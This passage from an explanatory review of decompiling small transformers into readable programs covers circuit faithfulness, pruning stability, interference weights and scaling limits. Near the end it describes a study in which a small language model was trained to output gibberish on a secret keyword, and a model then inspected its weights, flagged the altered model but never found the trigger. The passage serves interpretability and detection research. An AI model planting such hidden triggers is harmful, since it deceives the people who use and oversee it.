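| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixed examples did well on both tasks, but 98% of its edges also occurred in at least one of the other two circuits. It was largely a combination of two mechanisms, which its high score did not show.

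Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, difficulty or subject of four tasks and tested whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. They compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. The circuits transferred in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, so the seven pairs that failed in both directions are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

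To separate such mechanisms, they grouped examples by which edges mattered most and searched for a circuit in each group. This largely separated the two variants in all seven of those pairs. For the other pairs, the results were not consistently more structured than those from random groups.

A decompiled program is less likely to hide a mixture, because each operation has its own line. In the counting program, for instance, separate lines start, continue and end the count. But the 90% criterion allows some disagreement, so pruning could remove a mechanism that matters only for rare inputs.

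### Why single parts can look arbitrary

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that inspecting individual parts of a transformer can reveal very little about its algorithm. They studied languages of balanced brackets with several bracket types, where "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. The textbook method for checking these strings keeps a stack of open brackets, and a transformer that used it might have an attention head that attends to the last bracket still open.

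Wen and colleagues considered two-layer transformers whose first layer reports only each bracket's type and nesting depth. A completed pair of brackets should have no effect on what may come next, so the contributions of its two halves must cancel in the second layer. Let $s(x,y)$ be the attention score that a bracket $x$ gives to an earlier bracket $y$. For a matching pair $o$ and $c$, the proof requires

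$$
s(x,o)-s(x,c)=s(x',o)-s(x',c)
$$

for any two closing brackets $x$ and $x'$. The difference between the two scores must be the same whichever closing bracket is attending. The ratio of the two attention weights is then fixed, and the network can choose value vectors that cancel at that ratio. Under mild conditions, every model that predicts optimally at all lengths must satisfy this equation, and a suitable MLP can turn any attention pattern that satisfies it into a correct model.

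Many patterns do, including uniform attention, where both differences are zero. Trained models showed similar variety. They reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention usually did not resemble a stack.

A second theorem shows that one can approximate any transformer by pruning a sufficiently large random one. This means a single matrix from the large network is not enough to identify the algorithm. It also means that pruning can, in principle, create an algorithm that was not there before.

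The first result is not an objection to decompilation, because decompilation analyses the whole network together. Huang and colleagues' program for brackets up to four deep has uniform attention, which would be uninformative by itself. A reader can see the rules only by also examining the MLP that receives the averages. The second result is more troubling for Huang and colleagues, because their method relies on pruning.

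### How stable the recovered programs are

Huang and colleagues can reply that their procedure usually leads to similar programs. They checked 21 decompiled models, excluding one with an empty graph, and compared all the pruning runs that exceeded 90% match accuracy. In 10 models, every such run gave the same program. In 17 models, including those 10, every run's graph either contained the published graph or was contained in it, so the runs differed in how much they kept rather than in which of two separate routes they followed.

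They also compared the programs from the experiment with ten random seeds per task. Where possible, the last column below gives the average correlation between corresponding matrices and vectors in models with the same graph.

| Task | Decompiled models | Different graphs | Different programs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 | – |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |
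| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Sort | 10 | 1 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Count | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Copy, no token repeated | 7 | 3 | 3 | 0.94 |
| Copy in reverse, no token repeated | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Copy, no pair of neighbours repeated | 7 | 7 | 4 | – |

On four of the eight tasks there were fewer programs than graphs, so some of the variety that circuit researchers report may only be in where a network performs an operation. The models for the most frequent bit had only one head each, so their graphs cannot have differed in which head they used. For these models, the step that replaces operations with named primitives probably removed the differences. Sorting had more programs than graphs. For copying in reverse, the correlation of 0.67 shows that models with the same graph can still have noticeably different matrices.

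The agreement across seeds answers part of the objection, because a method that picked arbitrarily among many equally good programs would not return the same one so often. But each seed produces a different model, and a procedure that always favours the shortest program could return the same one for models that work differently.

The runs on a single model are more relevant, but they were not fully independent. Huang and colleagues varied only the sparsity penalties, and several later runs could start from the same partly pruned graph, which makes nested results more likely. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they did not penalize overlap with earlier solutions. They also did not compare the agreement between runs with a random baseline. The networks are also small, so they have fewer possible alternative graphs. The component graph of a sorting model with one layer and one head has 13 edges, compared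 with more than 32,000 in GPT-2 small.

### Trained parts that can repair a damaged model

At each stage of pruning, Huang and colleagues also train new parts to keep the outputs unchanged, and these parts could compensate for the loss of something the original model used.

The replacement vectors from optimal ablation and the constants added to each node's input carry no information about the model's input, but they can change how other parts of the model process it. Suppose a neuron subtracts 1 from its input and returns the result if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If its input always lies between 0 and 1, the neuron always returns 0 in the original model. A trained constant that adds 1 to the input makes the neuron return its original input unchanged. The pruned model could then rely on a neuron that did nothing in the original model.

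Refitted MLPs are a greater concern because they compute new functions of the input. Huang and colleagues train them to preserve the model's final outputs rather than the original MLP's outputs, so a replacement could take over work that another part of the model used to do.

These repairs are limited because an MLP cannot fetch a token from elsewhere in the string. In the program for copying without repeats, attention does all the fetching and no MLP remains, so a refitted MLP cannot be responsible for the result. A refitted MLP could more plausibly be responsible in the programs for sorting and for brackets up to four deep, where an MLP performs an important step.

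The 26 models that could not be decompiled also show that the trained parts cannot repair everything. They are an imperfect control, though, because many of them gave erratic answers on long inputs, and those answers would be hard to reproduce with any program. A better control would use the procedure to try to extract a behaviour that the model has no reason to contain, as Drori did with weight-sparse models. If it still returned short programs with high match accuracy, the trained parts would be supplying too much of the behaviour themselves.

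### Tests that go beyond the outputs

Unusual inputs can distinguish programs that agree on ordinary ones. For instance, the program for brackets up to four deep treats "b a" like "a b". The model's training data contained only valid strings, so "b a" would be a new test. If the model's predictions for the two differed, the recovered program would be missing something. The difference might not matter for valid strings, however, because models can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

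Sun and Toneva propose a test that compares internal representations. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. To compare two models, they first make variants of each by changing parts outside its circuit, which should leave the algorithm intact. Then they check whether each model's representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other model. If $s$ is the number of times this is true in $2n$ comparisons, the score is

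$$
1-\left|\frac{s}{n}-1\right|
$$

If both models run the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, so $s=n$ and the score is 1. If each is always closer to its own variant, $s=2n$ and the score is 0.

On hand-written programs for recognizing permutations, the average score was 0.43 between pairs of the four programs that sort the list, and 0.01 between a sorting program and one of the two that count. So the test distinguished sorting from counting, which accuracy could not do. In principle, researchers could compile a recovered program back into a transformer and compare it with the original model in the same way. But making the variants requires knowing which parts lie outside the circuit, so any mistake in finding the circuit would also affect the test.

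The most direct test is to change an intermediate variable in the program, make the corresponding change in the original, unpruned model, and see whether both give the same new answer. Huang and colleagues' translation makes this possible for trained models because it specifies which vector in the residual stream encodes each variable. For example, when the copying program runs on "14 23 6 9", the 6 has the label 23 and the 9 has the label 6. Swapping the two labels makes the program output 9 after 23 instead of 6. If swapping the corresponding vectors in the original model also makes it output 9, the model uses these labels as the program does. If the model still outputs 6, it has another way of getting the answer that the program leaves out.

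## Why larger language models resist decompilation

The models that Huang and colleagues decompiled have at most four layers and vocabularies of up to about 150 tokens, and each was trained on a single task. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and it was trained on web pages about many subjects. More computing power would solve only some of the problems with decompiling a model like this.

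### Path growth

With split MLPs, each layer of the exact translation multiplies the number of variables by $2(1+H)$, which is 26 for GPT-2 small's 12 heads per layer. After 12 layers, the two initial variables have become

$$
2\times 26^{12}\approx 1.9\times 10^{17}
$$

The table applies the line-count formula to three models. All the figures are calculations, because nobody could write out the two larger programs. The last column treats Llama-3B, an open language model with 28 layers of 24 heads each, as if it had GPT-2's design.

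| | Small model | GPT-2 small | Llama-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers × heads | 4 × 4 | 12 × 12 | 28 × 24 |
| Growth in variables per layer | 10 times | 26 times | 50 times |
| Variables after the last layer | 20,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10⁴⁷ |
| `select` lines | 16 million | 6 × 10³² | 5 × 10⁹³ |

Leaving the MLPs whole reduces GPT-2 small's program to about 5 × 10¹³ variables and 2 × 10²⁶ `select` lines, which is still impractical.

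Huang and colleagues avoid the full program by pruning the component graph first, and GPT-2 small's component graph has only about 32,000 edges. But the later stages expand the graph that remains, so staged pruning helps only if the first stage leaves a sparse graph. If each remaining head takes its value input from a single earlier node, a chain of ten heads has one path. If the route branches three ways at each of ten layers, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths, and a head that uses all of them in both its query and its key needs about 3.5 billion `select` lines.

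Pruning might reduce a larger model to a small graph on narrow tasks. Researchers have found circuits of a few hundred edges in GPT-2 small, and Edge Pruning reduced CodeLlama-13B to about a thousand edges, using roughly 1,100 GPU-hours per circuit. But each circuit reproduces only one behaviour on one kind of prompt. A graph that predicts ordinary text as well as the full model would have to include the edges for every behaviour.

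### Tables over a full vocabulary

With a vocabulary of 26 letters, a `select` that compares tokens with tokens has 676 entries, which fit in a small heatmap. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion, so one line of the program would contain about 20 times as many numbers as the whole model has weights. Newer models have larger vocabularies. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) reports 248,000 tokens for Qwen 3.5 4B, an open model from Alibaba, which would mean about 62 billion entries per table.

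Operations that combine tokens grow even faster. The copying program that builds triples of tokens needs 4,096 triples for a vocabulary of 16 numbers. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁴.

The 2.5 billion attention scores for a head in GPT-2 small are hard to interpret. The head has only about 100,000 query and key weights, so training cannot set the scores independently. Many must be side effects of others, and a reader cannot tell from a score alone whether it has a purpose. Storing the scores is a lesser problem, because software can calculate any of them from the model's much smaller matrices when needed.

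### Interference weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Anthropic researchers Turner, Wu and Batson measured how common such side effects are. They trained a one-layer transformer without layer normalization on English text and code. The model has 2.9 million weights and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder, a network that imitates an MLP using more units, called features, that are easier to interpret.

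They then multiplied out the matrices along each path, much as the D-RASP translation does, to get tables of "virtual weights", which describe the direct effects of tokens, positions and features on one another and on the logits. The 2.9 million original weights became about 331 million virtual ones.

An interference weight is a virtual weight that does nothing useful or makes predictions worse, and exists only because many tokens and features share the same few dimensions. For example, when completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicted "E" after the token "IN", even though the largest direct weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text.

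Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. The helpfulness of a weight is the rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative score. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

$$
\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]
$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit on input $x$, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $p$. If a weight adds $c$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p$, its score is $\tfrac12c^2p(1-p)$. A weight that adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.0000045, while one that adds 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 scores about 0.026, nearly 6,000 times as much. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect on the output if other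 paths reliably make the token it favours very unlikely.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted these weights by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and both follow "IN" in the training text.

Small weights can also matter a great deal. One feature was active mainly on line breaks in code, and the weight from the line-break token to this feature was among the most effective, even though it was among the weaker positive ones. The largest positive weights came from positions, but the contribution of position through attention almost cancelled its direct contribution. For a feature that responded to Chinese text, the largest weights were also the useful ones, so size is an unreliable guide to which weights matter.

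Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from around 3.3. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But 30% of the 331 million virtual weights is still about 99 million, over 30 times as many weights as the original model has. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, predictions became much worse. Nearly half of the virtual weights in a random sample were helpful on average, so a better way of ranking them would probably not make the model much sparser.

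These results limit what a reader can learn from the tables in a D-RASP program. For a language model, the tables would still give the exact contribution of each path, but a large entry might not have a purpose. In the small models it usually does, partly because they have enough dimensions to give each token its own direction. Huang and colleagues' model for finding the most frequent letter, for example, has 256 dimensions for 26 letters. Tokens have to share dimensions in Turner and colleagues' model, which has 256 for 4,096 tokens. Someone who read its largest entries as rules would wrongly conclude that "utions" follows "IN".

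Ablation avoids this mistake because it measures effects instead of sizes, but the result is still long. The growth of paths with depth doesn't contribute to the problem here, because this model has only one layer. Turner and colleagues suspect that a sparse description would need different variables. For example, rules about parts of speech or languages might replace thousands of entries for individual tokens.

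### Parts that GPT-2 does not have

Current language models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect their translation into programs. Sah lists the main differences as obstacles to the reverse task, compiling programs into pretrained models.

GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token embedding, which is why the attention score splits into separate tables for tokens and positions. Many newer models use rotary positions instead. They add nothing to the stream, but rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The score for two tokens then depends on the distance between them:

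$$
\alpha(i,s)=\text{token}(i)^\top\,\big(E^\top Q^\top R_{s-i}\,K E\big)\;\text{token}(s)
$$

Here $R_{s-i}$ is the rotation for that distance. There is no `pos` variable, and every distance has its own table indexed by pairs of tokens. D-RASP can add a token score to a position score, but it has no direct way to make one depend on the other. A variable with an entry for every combination of token and position would allow this, but it would need about 51 million entries for GPT-2's vocabulary and 1,024 positions. A new form of `select` that allows a different table for each distance would be simpler, so a better language could probably handle rotary positions.

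The MLPs have changed too. In a gated MLP, each neuron multiplies two different readings of the stream:

$$
\text{MLP}(u)=W_{\text{down}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}u)\odot(W_{\text{up}}u)\big)
$$

where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The exact translation can still include such an MLP, since `element_wise_op` accepts any function. Splitting it into functions with one input each becomes harder, because a sum of such functions cannot reproduce a product. Ordinary MLPs can combine inputs in this way as well, but gated ones have a multiplication built into every neuron.

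Normalization remains an obstacle because most of these models use RMSNorm, which still divides each activation vector by its root mean square. Sah reports that the resulting scale factor varies more than 250-fold across tokens and layers. A separate constant for each layer could account for the differences between layers, but not those between tokens. Removing normalization by fine-tuning, as researchers did with GPT-2, would change the model.

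Normalization and gating also interact. Sah proves that if a gated MLP has no bias terms and its input shrinks by a factor $\lambda$, its output shrinks at least in proportion to $\lambda^2$. A single such MLP therefore cannot test at every possible scale whether a number exceeds a threshold. Sah's compiler needs two layers for this test, which takes one line in D-RASP. If trained models do something similar, an analyst would have to recognize an operation spread across several layers.

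Some recent models do not use attention in most of their layers. In Qwen 3.5 4B, 24 of the 32 layers instead keep a running summary of the text, which they update at each token. D-RASP has no operation for this.

None of these differences prevents a model from running an exact algorithm. Sah added circuits for six-digit addition, subtraction and multiplication to Qwen 3.5 4B and IBM's Granite 4.2 3B without any training, and the models reached 100% and 99.17% accuracy on his main arithmetic test. However, he gave the circuits their own new coordinates in the residual stream, 2,555 in Qwen and 1,140 in Granite, whereas an algorithm learned in training would share its coordinates with everything else the model does. Each circuit also has more than a million nonzero weights.

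### MLPs that store facts

In Huang and colleagues' small models, MLPs often followed a short rule even when the library had no name for them, but an MLP in a language model may not follow any short rule.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, describe MLPs as the layers that add new concepts to the residual stream. In their example, one layer detects the name Michael Jordan, another detects the subject of sport, and the two together indicate that the text is about basketball. Some of this knowledge is memorized. Nothing in an athlete's name reveals which sport he plays, so the part of a program that replaced such an MLP would need a database-like list with one entry per athlete, whatever primitives the program used.

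A database would still be readable if someone could extract it. Superposition makes extraction difficult because no neuron corresponds to a single entry. Transcoders and similar tools are designed to separate the concepts, but they replace the MLP with an approximation.

### Text without a single algorithm

Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a simple RASP program could express a whole language model, because predicting its training text requires so many different abilities, from grammar to knowledge of the world. Even a perfect decompiler would return a very long program if the model does thousands of unrelated things.

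Match accuracy would also be hard to use as a measure of success for larger models. On texts of 1,024 tokens, a program with independent errors would have to agree with the model at about 99.99% of positions to reach a match accuracy of 90%. In ordinary text, several continuations are often about equally likely, so a tiny error in the logits can change which one ranks first. Researchers could compare probabilities instead, but they would need to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

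A more realistic aim is to recover sub-programs for particular tasks, which Huang and colleagues think language models may contain. The analyst then has to choose the examples that define the task. Rai and colleagues found with addition and boxes that a single circuit can combine two mechanisms without its score revealing this.

### Partial descriptions of language models

Induction heads are the best evidence that language models contain such sub-programs. In a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", these heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word after it. The recovered program for copying without repeats uses the same procedure. As evidence that real language models have induction heads, Huang and colleagues cite 2022 work by Olsson and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Yin and Steinhardt, *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?*

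An induction head is still only a small part of a language model's program. In the small copying model, whatever the head fetches becomes the answer, but in a language model the head's output is one contribution among many, so the copying rule predicts the next word only when copying outweighs the other contributions. Huang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether their method can extract this sub-program from a language model.

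Attribution graphs, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, cover more of the computation. The researchers build a replacement model that uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs, then trace how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the output. A graph might show, for example, that features for an athlete and for sport both raise the probability of "basketball".

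Limiting the graph to one prompt makes it much smaller, because most features are inactive on that prompt. According to Turner and colleagues, this was also a way to avoid interference weights. Anthropic researchers had earlier found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has many virtual weights between features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and such weights never appear in a graph. However, each graph covers only one prompt, and it describes the replacement model, which may differ from the original. The first version of the method also used the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, though Kamath and colleagues (2025) later analysed how features determine attention.

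In Sparse Weight Decomposition, Yan and colleagues replace each dense matrix with two sparse ones. The method works on the weights themselves, so it is not tied to one prompt. Replacing every attention and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small gave a loss of 3.90, which further training of the nonzero entries reduced to 3.44. A model trained from scratch with about the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45, but needed 2.9 billion tokens instead of 21 million. In Qwen3.5-27B, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

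The result is a set of simpler units, not a program. Yan and colleagues examined six of the highest-ranked units in GPT-2's circuit for the war-dates task and guessed each unit's meaning from the 20 contexts in which it was most active. Four seemed to respond to numbers, quantities or measurements, and the other two to syntax or named entities. These labels do not explain how the units together compare one year with another. Yan and colleagues also found that units feeding into an MLP's nonlinear step interact, so a reader cannot always interpret them separately.

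### Python programs for attention heads

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a decompilation of a whole pretrained language model. The closest attempt covers only attention patterns. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 write a Python program for each of the 1,664 attention heads in four pretrained models, including GPT-2 small and Llama-3B. Claude saw examples of where a head attended in simple children's stories and had to write code that would predict the same pattern from the text alone. It could revise each program once, after seeing the program's best and worst results. The full set of programs cost about $150.

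To compare a program's attention weights $\hat A$ with the real ones $A$, they divided the overlap by the combined total:

$$
\text{IoU}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}
$$

If a head divides its attention as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the program puts all its attention on the first token, the score is 0.6/1.4, or 43%. The best program for each head scored 69% on average in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3B, so heads were not less predictable in the larger models.

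Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs. Doing this for the best-scoring quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average across three models. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a rise in loss of about 0.15.) Using programs from the wrong category for only 5% to 10% of the heads raised perplexity by more than 1,000%.

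This is good evidence that simple code can predict where many heads attend. But many of the easiest heads to predict in GPT-2 attend mainly to the first token, and these may contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting the best-scoring heads did no more harm than replacing them with programs until about a quarter were gone. For 95.8% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head. The programs may therefore describe common types of attention better than the particular rule each head follows.

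The method also doesn't explain what a head copies or what the MLPs compute. In D-RASP terms, it replaces the `select` lines and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Because the programs imitate attention patterns without using the query and key weights, they may not select targets the same way the heads do.

### Language models as decompilers

A capable enough language model might do the remaining work that human readers now do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found that current models can already do this for networks with a simple design. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the weights of a small network that plays the video game Breakout. Then they gave the weights to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to Astra. Each wrote a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested, although neither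 was allowed to run the network.

That network was practically a compiled program. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, and many of its units worked as on/off switches. Trained networks were much harder to read. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three new games, Astra could usually identify from the weights where objects appeared on the board, but it mostly missed the rules, such as which action hits a target. A person can also see the positions in a simple heatmap of the first layer.

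Language models were even harder to decompile. In one test, Goworek and colleagues trained two small language models with 190 million weights each, one of them to write gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. Astra could read both sets of weights as text but could not run any code. It picked out the altered model in all ten attempts, mainly because a few rarely used tokens had unusual embeddings. It never identified the keyword or described what the model would do.

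Such models can find and repair specific faults using ordinary programming tools. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. The edit stopped the model from repeating itself endlessly, and critics cited by Goworek and colleagues argue that this explains the improvement better than any gain in mathematical ability. Astra located a fault but did not recover the procedure the model uses to solve the problems.
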